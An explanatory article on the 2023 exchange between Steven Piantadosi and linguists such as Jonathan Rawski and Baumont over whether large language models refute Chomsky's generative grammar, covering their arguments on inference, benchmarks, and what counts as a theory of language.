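# Jonathan Rawski and the 2023 linguists' debate over language models and generative grammar

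## What did Piantadosi claim in 2023, and who answered him?

In March 2023 Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a long manuscript that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind programs such as ChatGPT, refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. Chomsky's ideas have shaped the study of grammar since the 1950s. The linguist Jonathan Rawski and a co-author, Baumont, replied that same month with a one-page paper titled "Modern language models refute nothing", and several other linguists also replied. The dispute draws on older ideas about what grammar is and how children acquire it.

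### Grammar, children and next-word prediction

Generative grammar is the research tradition that Chomsky began. Generative linguists describe what a speaker knows as a formal system of rules or principles that separates the sentences of a language from other strings of words. Most English speakers accept "I say she walks" and reject "I say she walk", usually without being able to say why, and generative linguists try to explain the difference. In Minimalism, a recent version of the theory, the grammar copies the subject's person and number onto the verb, and limits on that copying rule out the bad sentence, as Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) explain in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*.

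Universal Grammar is the part of this knowledge that generative linguists take to be inborn. It is a set of limits on all human grammars, not the grammar of a particular language such as English or Japanese. One proposed limit is that grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases and not on the order of the words. If that is right, no language should make its verbs agree with whichever noun comes third in the sentence, even though such a rule would be easy to state.

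The main argument that anything of the kind is inborn is the poverty of the stimulus, which starts from how little language children hear. Kodner and colleagues put it at no more than about ten million words a year. At around three, most children know fewer than a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the people around them.

The sentences children hear are also consistent with several grammars. From "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" a child could conclude that English forms a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only in longer sentences such as "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain", where the first rule yields the ungrammatical "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" Generative linguists hold that children settle on the second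 rule without needing correction, and conclude that something in the child must favour it from the start. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. Every learner has some, and the debate is over how much children need and whether any of it is specific to language.

An LLM, by contrast, learns from one task, predicting the next word of a text (strictly, the next piece of a word). The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the word that actually follows a little more probable next time. The idea of training a model to predict the next word goes back at least to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1990.

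Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, illustrates the result with a story about ants sinking an aircraft carrier, written by ChatGPT, which was never given a grammar. In the story, the other ants are "shocked and amazed by Alex's" proposal. To produce the name, the model had to draw on a word dozens of places back, which older models that looked only at the last few words could not do.

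### Piantadosi's case against Chomsky

Generative linguists have proposed many inborn principles, such as binding principles, which govern what words like "herself" can refer to, and island constraints, which block questions such as "What did you meet the man who bought?" Piantadosi says LLMs handle almost all the key phenomena even though their engineers built in none of these principles. He calls the models' architecture "relatively unconstrained" and thinks its success more or less settles the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate against the generative side. When he gave ChatGPT the accordion sentence, its first answer was the correct question.

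Piantadosi grants that a network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and that a trained model which gets binding right may be computing something similar to a binding principle. But he denies that the principle had to be there before learning began.

Piantadosi also claimed that a system can pick out syntactic form without treating syntax as separate from meaning. In 1957 Chomsky offered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense, to show that grammar is independent of meaning. An LLM has no separate components for the two. It represents a word as a vector, a long list of numbers that reflect both what the word means and where it can appear in a sentence. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like Chomsky's, it produced ten with the same sequence of two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb, including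 "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully". He conceded that the new sentences were odd but not meaningless, probably because meaningless language is rare in the training text, and his critics emphasized this weakness.

Piantadosi also claims, drawing on the linguist Marco Baroni, that LLMs are themselves theories of language. On this view, training is a search through a huge space of possible theories for the one that best predicts the text. That theory ends up in the model's parameters, in a form that linguists are not used to and cannot easily read. Piantadosi adds that researchers have tested these theories more rigorously than the generative ones. A variant of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a standard collection of grammatical tests, and as far as he could tell nobody had entered a Minimalist grammar.

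Much of the paper is about method. Piantadosi objects to Chomsky's practice of stating principles and reasoning informally to their consequences. He wants linguists to build working models and compare them on data. He describes the "remarkable downfall" of Chomsky's approach and calls the success of neural networks "humiliating" for a subfield that had spent decades deriding them.

He also acknowledges that the models of early 2023 were worse at reasoning than at language, and that they trained on at least a few thousand times as much text as a child hears. Piantadosi predicts that small changes to their design would let them learn from much less. One section credits Chomsky with lasting contributions, including the insistence that grammar is a real mental computation and the discovery of sentence types that any theory has to explain, many of them found by others in his tradition.

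Piantadosi first posted the paper in March 2023 on LingBuzz, an online archive where linguists share manuscripts. That summer he added a postscript answering Rawski and Baumont, Milway, Katzir, and Kodner and colleagues. In 2024 the paper came out as a chapter of *From Fieldwork to Linguistic Theory*, a volume in tribute to the linguist Dan Everett. It suited the volume because Everett is best known for arguing that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, lacks recursion (the embedding of a phrase inside another of the same kind). Chomsky and two colleagues had proposed recursion as a universal of human language, and Piantadosi cites the case against their proposal.

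Piantadosi slightly softened the wording of *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* for the book version but kept the title. In the abstract to the fifth LingBuzz version, he wrote that the rise of LLMs "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" that generative linguists have made. In the book, he wrote that the models "undermine strong claims". He also dropped the word "entire" from his earlier claim that machine learning has bypassed Chomsky's entire theoretical framework.

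### Rawski and Baumont

Rawski is a mathematical linguist. According to Stony Brook University's alumni profile, *Jonathan Rawski*, he earned a doctorate in linguistics there in 2021 and then became an assistant professor at San José State University, teaching general and computational linguistics. Most of his research concerns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, such as "any number of a's followed by the same number of b's." Because the rule is exact, researchers can prove what kind of machine can learn or compute the language, and can generate as much test data as they need.

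Rawski is a linguist who also does research on neural networks. *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages* (Valvoda, Saphra, Rawski and colleagues, 2022) examined whether neural networks learn to recombine known parts into larger new wholes. It used finite-state transducers, simple abstract machines that read one string and write out another, to produce an unlimited supply of datasets. Rawski has kept working on the mathematics of transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, including in *Probability Distributions Computed by Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025).

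Rawski had been in a similar exchange in 2019, when he and Jeffrey Heinz, later a co-author of the longest reply to Piantadosi, published a response to the linguist Joe Pater. Pater had suggested that modern neural networks threaten the learnability argument for a rich Universal Grammar. Kodner and colleagues paraphrase a line from the response as "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." In other words, not knowing what a network is predisposed to learn does not mean it has no predispositions.

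Baumont is harder to identify. Kodner and colleagues list the co-author as J. Baumont, but Fulton (2023), in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*, lists L. Baumont. The "J." may be a mistake, since it is also Rawski's first initial. Neither bibliography gives Baumont's full name or field.

### The replies in order

On 8 March 2023 the *New York Times* published "The False Promise of ChatGPT", an essay by Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. It was the best-known piece from that month, but it was not a reply to Piantadosi. They wrote that such programs are useful "in some narrow domains" but have "ineradicable defects" and differ profoundly from the way humans reason and use language. Piantadosi quotes the essay in his paper and objects that current models already get several of its examples right, including "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is so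 stubborn that nobody can talk to him.

Roni Katzir of Tel Aviv University gave the first direct answer in this group, *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023). He finds it remarkable to propose that LLMs are better linguistic theories than anything generative linguists have produced, though he does not object to studying them with the tools of cognitive science, which others had already done fruitfully. One version of the reply is dated 26 April, but an earlier one was circulating by 23 March, when Fulton cited it.

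Rawski and Baumont posted their reply on LingBuzz after Katzir's, also in March. They accuse Piantadosi of affirming the consequent, a logical fallacy, and argue that a scientific theory must explain as well as predict.

Matthew Fulton's note of 23 March is partly a commentary on their page. Like them, he doubts that a tool is a theory just because it makes good predictions. He calls Piantadosi's paper a "diatribe", though he also describes his own reply as puerile. He criticizes generative linguists too, writing that every theory of language is premature and that the theories linguists now have are partly "scarecrows", useful constructions whose grounding in fact is still incomplete.

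Dan Milway's four-page *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)* is undated, but its LingBuzz number falls between those of Fulton's paper and Kodner and colleagues' paper. Milway first objects to Piantadosi's title, arguing that one can refute a claim or a theory but not an approach, which is neither true nor false. He says Piantadosi never addresses what he regards as Chomsky's real criticism, that an LLM would learn an impossible language as readily as English. An impossible language is an invented one whose rules, on the generative view, no human language could have.

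Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz, all at Stony Brook, where Rawski had studied, finished their reply in August. They argue that children learn from far less data than LLMs do, that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism, that LLMs predict without explaining, and that researchers need a theory of grammar to know what to look for when testing a model's grammar. They write that these points "complement and elaborate on" those of Katzir and of Rawski and Baumont.

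Kodner and colleagues' reply is 28 pages long, nine of them mostly bibliography. It discusses learning theory and the flaws of particular test sets, and makes a positive case for what generative linguistics explains. Rawski and Baumont's one-page reply focuses on whether Piantadosi's conclusion follows from his evidence.

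## If a language model behaves like a speaker, what does that show?

Rawski and Baumont's central charge is that Piantadosi affirms the consequent. As Piantadosi reports it in his postscript, they object to his treating a model that matches human behaviour and brain recordings as a good candidate for what people actually do. Laid out in steps, the reasoning they criticize is:

1. If a language model worked the way people do, it would behave the way people do.
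2. It does behave the way people do.
3. So it works the way people do.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. Piantadosi illustrates the error with the example of swimming, which makes people wet. Somebody who is wet may have been swimming, but may also have taken a shower or walked through the rain. The objection doesn't show that the conclusion is false, just as being wet doesn't rule out having been swimming.

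Fulton, commenting on the same page, adds the example of a card-playing machine. Its builders study the literature on card players and adjust it so that its moves closely match those of professionals around the world. Fulton asks why the machine's principles should explain the mind of a card player.

Piantadosi agrees that his argument is not deductive, and replies that very little in science is. If the equations of thermodynamics correctly predicted how a steam engine he built would behave, he would be more confident that thermodynamics is true, and he finds it strange to call that a fallacy. Scientists believe theories because the theories predict the data, and Bayesian inference, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, makes this reasoning exact.

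That answers the charge as long as he claims only that the match makes a shared mechanism more likely. It doesn't show how much more likely, and the increase could be tiny.

### How much the match should count

Let S be the hypothesis that a model shares the human mechanism, and B the observation that it behaves like a speaker. Bayes's rule gives the probability of S once B is known:

P(S | B) = P(B | S) × P(S) / [P(B | S) × P(S) + P(B | not S) × P(not S)]

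The numbers that follow are invented, to show how the rule works. Say the probability of a shared mechanism is 0.1 at the start, and a model that had one would behave like a speaker with probability 0.9. If a model with some other mechanism would behave like a speaker with probability 0.6, then

P(S | B) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54) ≈ 0.14

If a model with some other mechanism would do so with probability only 0.05, then

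P(S | B) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 0.67

How strongly a model's behaviour suggests that it shares a mechanism with human speakers depends on how easily other mechanisms produce the same behaviour. If they produce it easily, observing it barely changes the probability of a shared mechanism, but if they rarely produce it, the same observation can make a shared mechanism the more likely explanation.

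Rawski and Baumont also seem to have argued that neural networks' success with language is uninformative, because such networks could learn to approximate anything. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, by the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), lists them among several critics who say this. In the calculation, their argument amounts to setting both probabilities of the behaviour at 0.9, which leaves the estimate at its starting value of 0.1. Piantadosi's appeal to induction does not help him here, because the argument is already about how strong the inductive evidence is.

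Futrell and Mahowald think it would be harder for other mechanisms to produce the same behavior. They rely on what the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call the Contravariance Principle, which says that a hard problem, one that imposes many competing demands at once, has few solutions, so different systems that solve it tend to resemble each other. Sorting a list of numbers is easy, and programmers have found scores of ways to do it. Vision is a hard problem, and when researchers trained an artificial network to recognize objects, its early layers came to detect edges, as early visual processing in the brain does, and its later layers corresponded to later stages of processing in the primate brain. Futrell and Mahowald expect some similarities in language too, though they say these are not yet as clear as in vision.

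The principle applies only if the two systems are solving the same problem, and Kodner and colleagues deny that they are. In the mathematical theory of learning, the data available to the learner are part of what defines a problem. A child and an LLM learn from such different amounts of data that, by this definition, they face different problems. Their solutions might still overlap, but the principle gives less reason to expect it.

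### Two clocks and a cheating student

Kodner and colleagues make Rawski and Baumont's point using the term multiple realizability, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Their main example comes from the cognitive scientists Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. Two clocks look identical and show the same time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so you would learn nothing about the inside of one by opening the other.

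Guest and Martin wrote about neuroscientists who compare artificial networks with brain scans, not about Piantadosi, whose paper appeared three months after a journal accepted theirs in December 2022. They find that these researchers often reason that if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do. The conditional should run the other way: if a model does what humans do, its output should correlate with human data. Under the corrected conditional, nothing about a model's mechanism follows from its success in matching the data, and anyone who draws such a conclusion is affirming the consequent.

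They also notice that researchers treat failure more leniently. A network may label a picture of a panda as a gibbon after somebody changes the pixels in ways people cannot see. Researchers then tend to say the network needs different training or design, and seldom conclude that it is unlike a human.

Guest and Martin write that a model might be exactly like human cognition, but that its behaviour alone cannot safely establish this. They add in a footnote that they don't advocate applying deductive rules to inductive problems, so they and Piantadosi are closer on the logic than the word "fallacy" suggests. They ask for an explicit account of how the model relates to the mind, which the data can then support or undermine.

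Kodner and colleagues conclude that other evidence must first make a model plausible, and they think the other evidence about LLMs is unfavourable. Besides the difference in data, they cite backpropagation, which traces a network's errors backwards to adjust its parameters and which neuroscientists consider biologically implausible in its standard form. They also cite the context window, the text a model can draw on at once. GPT-3's window held about 2,000 words or pieces of words, and people have no comparable verbatim memory.

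In the Bayesian example, these differences lower the starting probability. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the more favourable calculation would give a final probability of about 0.15. But the differences may matter less than they seem to. Futrell and Mahowald cite work that found close parallels between how transformers track agreement and an independently developed account of how people retrieve words from memory.

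Cao gave Piantadosi a similar example in a public discussion that Kodner and colleagues describe. Two students pass an exam with the same mark, one by cheating and the other by understanding the material. Their marks do not show that they did the same thing. To learn more, an examiner needs other evidence, such as whether one of them was passing notes.

The example matters for a part of Piantadosi's case that does not need a shared mechanism. He argues that a system can discover hierarchy, the nesting of phrases inside phrases, without having it built in, and that predicting words can teach most of grammar. His evidence is that LLMs have done both. A single working example proves that something is possible, whatever goes on inside it, so the charge of affirming the consequent does not apply to this argument. But a model that passed its grammar tests by cheating would prove nothing about learning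 grammar.

### Successes, failures and shortcuts

The computational linguists Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argue that a model's successes are more informative than its failures, because a success proves that some network can do the task, whereas a failure may reflect only the current state of the technology. Piantadosi agrees, but Kodner and colleagues think this is backwards. They say a success could come from an unhumanlike mechanism or a badly designed test, while a failure at least shows that the particular model, trained the way it was, is not a good model of human cognition. They concede that such a failure does not rule out neural networks as a class.

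Their best example of an informative failure concerns a pattern in children's errors. Children often say "feeled" for "felt", and such errors make up 5% to 10% of the forms they produce in studies of English, German and Spanish. They rarely make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", which accounts for about 0.2% in English. Networks have become far more accurate at forming past tenses since the 1980s, but Kodner and colleagues report that they still do not reproduce this asymmetry, a difference from children that high accuracy would not have revealed.

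Whether failures tell us more than successes, though, depends on the test. With the invented numbers from before, when other mechanisms produce the behaviour with probability 0.6, a success multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 1.5 and a failure divides them by 4. When they produce it with probability 0.05, a success multiplies the odds by 18 and a failure divides them by 9.5. So Kodner and colleagues are right about tests that are easy to pass by other means, but Warstadt and Bowman's preference for successes makes more sense for tests that are hard to pass that way.

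At least part of BLiMP, a widely used grammar test that Warstadt and Bowman helped create, looks easy to pass without the knowledge it is meant to test. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes by assigning the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The items on subject-verb agreement are supposed to show whether a model can connect a verb to a subject some distance away. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of these items the subject and verb are next to each other, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children." In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." In both kinds, the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model that followed the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would get every agreement item right without representing phrases.

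The same rule solves a BLiMP set on reflexive pronouns such as "herself", on which GPT-2 scored 100%. In Zorro, a similar test for models trained on about as much language as a child hears, only the grammatical sentences in one set contain the letters "ing".

Neural networks are known for finding such shortcuts. Kodner and colleagues describe image classifiers that seemed to recognize skin cancer but were relying on the rulers and surgical ink in the photographs. Another model scored 65.7% on multiple-choice questions about pictures. It still scored 52.9% when given only the answer options, without the pictures or questions. Guessing would have given 25%.

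Kodner and colleagues say that none of this proves language models took the shortcuts in BLiMP. A model might pass because it has learned the grammar, and the test results would look the same either way. Futrell and Mahowald accept the general worry and note that even a simple model that counts short sequences of words does fairly well on some parts of BLiMP, though worse than a neural model.

They answer with studies that control what the model has seen. In one, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. The models still favoured "The key to the cabinets is on the table" over the version with "are", so they had not simply learned to match the verb to the nearest noun. But "key" is also the leftmost noun, so the models could still have been following the leftmost-noun rule. A sentence like "The dogs that the man owns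 are asleep" could rule this out, because the rule would wrongly give "own" instead of "owns".

Researchers can check more directly by looking inside the model. They can try to read grammatical structure off a network's internal states (probing), or change those states and see whether the output changes accordingly (causal intervention). In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that both methods show language models representing hierarchical structure, and that today's models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics. They add that the structures are sometimes wrong and do not always generalize as people's seem to. Kodner and colleagues had warned in 2023 that probing was not a complete solution, but this is the kind of evidence they asked for, and it counts against the view that models succeed only through shortcuts.

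### "Colorless green ideas"

The same dispute arises on a smaller scale over ChatGPT's ten imitations of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," which were not nonsensical. Piantadosi had explained this by saying that meaningless language is rare in the training text. Milway answers that people rarely hear meaningless language either, but can still produce it. He concludes that the model does not behave like a human on this point.

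Kodner and colleagues object that Piantadosi confuses the rare with the nonsensical. A unicorn can be blue and glittery, but nothing can be both colourless and green. They find only one pair of words in ChatGPT's ten sentences that might count as nonsense, "clouds dream", and a web search for it returned over a hundred thousand results. They also note that nearly every sentence follows the same template, with a colour followed by a word like "shiny" or "sparkly". ChatGPT had just explained that Chomsky's sentence is grammatical but meaningless. Kodner and colleagues think it repeated this explanation from its training data and then failed to apply it.

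Piantadosi replies that keeping the syntactic form while changing the words is evidence that the model knew some syntax and could separate it from meaning. He also complains that his critics never asked whether people given the same prompt would produce meaningless word pairs.

He has a point about the missing comparison. The prompt asked only for ten other sentences "like this", and many people might well have copied the pattern and missed the nonsense. But his own conclusion is also generous, because filling the template requires a grasp of word classes but is weak evidence about how phrases nest. Explaining a sentence and producing one may also draw on different abilities. Futrell and Mahowald note that models in general may use an entirely different system to answer explicit questions about grammar.

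Models have since become much better at such questions. Futrell and Mahowald asked Claude Opus 4.6 one that other critics had used against LLMs, whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. The model gave the answer the critics had intended and added that the answer might change if the invented verb did not take its subject and object the way "please" does.

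### Three claims about understanding

The debate involves three distinct claims: that a model performs as if it understood language, that it understands language, and that it understands language as humans do. Participants often move between these claims, and some of their arguments support stronger claims than others do.

Piantadosi's examples mostly support the claim about performance. He goes further by suggesting that a model's representations may be meaningful because of the roles they play in relation to one another, and he rejects the view that meaning requires a connection to the real world. That is an argument for some degree of real understanding, but it would not persuade someone who rejects the theory of meaning behind it. He does not claim that the models understand as humans do, and he says they remain informative even where their mechanisms turn out to differ from ours.

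Rawski and Baumont's objection means that we can't infer a humanlike mechanism from humanlike performance, and so can't go on to infer humanlike understanding. It does not show that the models lack such a mechanism or such understanding. One could make a parallel argument against inferring any understanding from performance, but neither Piantadosi nor Fulton reports that Rawski and Baumont made it, or that they took any position on whether machines understand. The passages that Futrell and Mahowald quote from Rawski's 2026 commentary with Jeffrey Heinz do not address that question either.

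Kodner and colleagues come closer to the question. They use the cheating student to argue against inferring understanding from a good score, and their doubts about BLiMP apply even to the claim about performance. They also quote the philosopher John Searle, who held that any understanding a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users, but their case does not depend on his view. When they say that ChatGPT does not seem to truly "understand", they mean only the distinction that Chomsky's sentence illustrates. Milway discusses whether the model behaves like a human and explains the human capacity for language, but not whether it understands in some other way.

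By 2026 the claim about performance was much harder to dispute. Futrell and Mahowald write that, now that people can hold long, coherent conversations with the leading models, it is hard to maintain that the models do not understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from humans. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, one of the commentaries they were answering, objects to going further and treating LLMs as models of the mind. Using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing such systems, he finds the case for LLMs problematic at the level of what they compute, poorly motivated at the level of the procedure they use, and clearly wrong at the level of physical form. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the physical differences are important, but reply that different architectures can arrive at similar representations, which researchers can use as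 hypotheses about the brain.

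## Can a language model be a theory of language?

Piantadosi uses an example from physics to defend his claim that a trained LLM is itself a theory of language. Suppose a physicist does not know whether a force weakens in proportion to distance (1/r) or to the square of the distance (1/r²). She can put both possibilities into one formula:

F(r, α) = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

Here F is the force, r is the distance, and α is a number she adjusts until the formula fits her measurements. The force falls off as 1/r if α is 1 and as 1/r² if α is 0. At a distance of 2, the formula gives 0.5 when α is 1 and 0.25 when α is 0. If she measured 0.26, the best value of α would be 0.04, and she would probably attribute the small difference to measurement error and accept the inverse-square law.

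She chose between two theories just by fitting a parameter. Piantadosi therefore sees "no bright line" between fitting parameters and advancing theory. He thinks training an LLM is the same kind of search with billions of parameters. Nobody builds the competing theories into the network, but networks are flexible enough to express almost any relationship, so some parameter settings will amount to a good theory.

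The difficulty is in reading the result. Piantadosi rewrites his formula to make the point:

F(r, α) = (α × (r − 1) + 1) / log((e^r)^r)

This formula simplifies to the first one, because log((e^r)^r) equals r², though it looks like a new law. A physicist who had only this version could predict forces correctly without noticing that she had found the inverse-square law. Piantadosi thinks linguists are in a similar position with LLMs.

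### Ptolemy and Copernicus

Rawski and Baumont answer with an example from astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the planets travel around the earth on epicycles, circles whose centres move along larger circles. Astronomers matched the observed positions very closely by adding and adjusting epicycles. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first matched them less well. It "predicted worse, yet explained far more," Rawski and Baumont write in a passage that Fulton quotes.

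They conclude that physics owes its success to explanatory power (how well a theory explains why the facts are as they are) rather than predictive adequacy (how closely its predictions match observations). They call a theory contained in a language model's workings a "tool-driven kludge".

Kodner and colleagues also use this case, asking whether medieval astronomers would ever have reached the sun-centred system if they had assumed that the right theory could be found within Ptolemy's. Chomsky had made a similar point in a 2012 interview that Piantadosi quotes. He said that somebody could feed endless videotapes of the view from a window into a huge computer and get better predictions of what happens next than any physics department would offer. But this would only approximate events, he said, and not give the understanding that science aims at.

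Piantadosi agrees that simplicity and explanation matter, but says Rawski and Baumont overlook the role of data. He says physicists test their theories against almost any alternative anyone can think of. The Large Hadron Collider cost $9 billion and the James Webb telescope $10 billion, and both were built to gather data. Generative linguists, by contrast, had not even entered SyntaxGym.

The history of astronomy supports Rawski and Baumont's claim that the theory with the better predictions can be the wrong one. But as Kodner and colleagues acknowledge, later versions of the sun-centred system both predicted and explained the planets' motions. The example therefore justifies keeping a theory that predicts poorly at first, but not keeping it indefinitely if its predictions don't improve.

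Piantadosi also questions how much Chomsky's theories explain. Chomsky traces much of grammar to Merge, which joins two elements into one, and calls Merge the minimal operation. Piantadosi asks why it should count as simpler than cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules and can carry out any computation. He adds that Newton's laws do not explain why those laws hold and not others. These complaints about the depth of generative explanations are reasonable, but they do not show that an LLM explains language more deeply.

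### Who supplied the hypotheses?

Kodner and colleagues think the force example supports their side. The physicist begins with two hypotheses from classical mechanics and understands both. She fits α only to find out which one matches the data. An LLM begins with no such hypotheses, so in their view the example describes a tool for testing theories, not a theory. They call the idea that a theory could be hidden in the approximator a "category error".

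They are right about the first formula, but the rewritten one is harder to dismiss. It contains the inverse-square law whether or not the physicist recognizes it, and she can recover the law with some algebra. But Piantadosi put the law there, whereas nobody put a grammar into GPT-3. Researchers will have to try to find out whether they can do anything like that algebra on billions of parameters.

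Milway accuses Piantadosi of a different category error, that of claiming to have refuted an "approach". Piantadosi replies that scholars often write that behaviorism was refuted, and that refuting an approach means showing that its core assumptions probably don't work.

Kodner and colleagues propose the three-body problem as a better analogy. Physicists have no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another, but neural networks have begun to predict those paths well. Nobody concludes that such a network should replace the theory of gravity. Milway makes a similar point about hurricanes and pandemics, which Piantadosi had cited as areas where scientists adjust models to fit data. Those models are built around equations from physics and biology, and they do not make either field obsolete.

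Both comparisons work only if linguistics already has an equivalent of the law of gravity. Everyone agrees on the law in the three-body case, and the network reduces the calculation needed. But the dispute in linguistics is over whether generative grammar is the right theory, so an analogy that treats it like the law of gravity will not persuade Piantadosi.

A more serious problem for the force example is that the physicist fits her formula to measurements of the force itself, while an LLM fits its parameters to text. Text depends on grammar, but also on word frequency, sentence length and facts about the world. In Futrell and Mahowald's example, GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. The model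 may still represent grammar, and researchers can look for it by comparing sentences that differ in only one respect. But the parameters that best predict text are at most a theory of text, with a theory of grammar mixed in.

### "Anything goes"

Chomsky objects that LLMs are too flexible to explain anything. He wrote to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that nobody could present the theory "Anything goes" at a physics conference, because it would accommodate everything impossible as well as every law of nature, known and unknown.

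Piantadosi replies that this confuses trained models with untrained ones. A trained model carries out one specific computation, so it no longer allows everything. An untrained model is flexible, but every learner has biases, and equally flexible learners can perform very differently. A simple three-layer network can in principle approximate any computable function, but it would be bad at predicting text. Older networks called LSTMs were also worse at this than transformers. These differences in performance are evidence about which design suits language.

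Futrell and Mahowald group Rawski and Baumont with Chomsky on the argument that networks can approximate anything. They compare this argument to a standard complaint about epicycles, that an astronomer with enough of them can reproduce any path, so reproducing the planets' paths reveals nothing about why the planets move that way.

Futrell and Mahowald reply in part that hard problems have few solutions. They also draw on a finding from machine learning. As researchers add parameters to a model, its error on new data rises for a while but then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Researchers used to expect that a very flexible model would memorize its training data and do badly on anything new. Futrell and Mahowald attribute the pattern to a soft bias towards simple solutions. A large network can represent strange and complicated rules but tends not to learn them, so the rules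 it does learn are informative.

This is a good answer to Chomsky's slogan, but it does not address the argument that Piantadosi and Fulton attribute to Rawski and Baumont, that a theory can predict better and explain less. That argument would apply even if epicycles could reproduce only the paths of real planets. Rawski and Baumont may also have claimed that networks can approximate anything, but neither Piantadosi nor Fulton reports this. A bias towards simplicity helps to explain why a network generalizes, but not why English verbs agree with their subjects, so the reported objection still stands.

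### The trained model and its architecture

A 2025 exchange in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* was about which part of an LLM could be the theory. Chesi (2025) thinks critics have mostly attacked trained models when they should have looked at the architecture, the design of the network before training. He compares the architecture to the Language Acquisition Device, generative linguists' term for the system that enables a child to acquire a language. He sees a trained LLM as more like an adult's grammar. Generative linguists distinguish the device from the grammar it makes possible, and he thinks LLMs call for the same distinction.

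On this view, an architecture can express a theory of what a learner brings to the data. An experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), which Kodner and colleagues cite for another purpose, shows how researchers might test such a theory. They trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted both a rule about nested structure and a rule about linear order. Transformers and LSTMs with attention (a mechanism for drawing on distant parts of the input) seemed to infer the structural rule, but LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks inferred the linear one. If children choose the structural rule from similarly ambiguous data, that is evidence for the architectures that do the same and against the others.

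Chesi's distinction also makes the theory much easier to state, because engineers can write down the design of a transformer in full, while nobody can read billions of trained parameters. But they cannot yet say exactly which languages that design favours and why, and an architecture will not explain much until somebody works that out.

### Does a theory have to make sense to people?

Milway complains that Piantadosi shows ChatGPT forming a correct question without explaining how it did so. Piantadosi admits that nobody knows how, but says the models' method is almost certainly not Chomsky's and works very well. He compares the current state of the field to the period when physicians knew that lemons treat scurvy but not why. This comparison concedes quite a lot, since those physicians could treat scurvy without having a theory of it.

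Piantadosi also denies that people must be able to grasp a theory intuitively. He thinks there is probably no simple theory of IBM's share price, or of why an oxygen molecule hits a particular spot on your eyeball, and that there might not be one for language either. Kodner and colleagues reply that economic policy still rests on economic theories, not just massive predictive models. They find the collective decisions of honeybees a better example, but point out that researchers also model individual insects explicitly.

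Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025), in the same exchange as Chesi, imagine a box that always predicts the next day's weather correctly. Nobody knows how it works, perhaps because aliens made it, and opening it would destroy it. They find it hard to imagine anyone seriously calling the box a theory of meteorology, because it gives people no understanding of the weather.

This objection seems right about the box. But researchers can open an LLM without destroying it, change one part, and run it again. If they come to understand how it works, the objection will no longer apply.

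### Opening the box

Some of the obstacles in 2023 were commercial. Kodner and colleagues point out that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture, its training data or how the company filtered the model's output, so nobody could replicate results obtained with it. They compare trusting a company's account of its own model to trusting a used-car salesperson. Milway adds that people outside OpenAI could not rule out that ChatGPT was built on generative theories of language.

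This is a strong objection to using ChatGPT as evidence, as Piantadosi did, but it doesn't apply to every LLM. Kodner and colleagues granted that open models such as LLaMa 2 helped somewhat, though they said these models were less open than the marketing suggested. Futrell and Mahowald now point to Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose non-profit developers have made the whole training process public. Researchers who use them know exactly what data the model was trained on and what its architecture is.

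Someone who knows how a model was made may still not know how it works. To find out, Futrell and Mahowald look to interpretability research, which includes probing and causal intervention. They cite a 2025 study by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald of sentences like "What did she buy?", where "what" comes first although it is the object of "buy". Its causal interventions revealed structure that several such constructions share. Another 2025 study, by Brinkmann and colleagues, found that models use shared representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages.

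The black-box objection is weaker than it was in 2023, but it still applies. Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly powerful method of interpretation can find structure that is not in the network. They doubt that anyone will find a tidy grammatical algorithm in a network or in the brain. They also say that LLMs have not matched linguistic theory at giving explanatory descriptions of human language.

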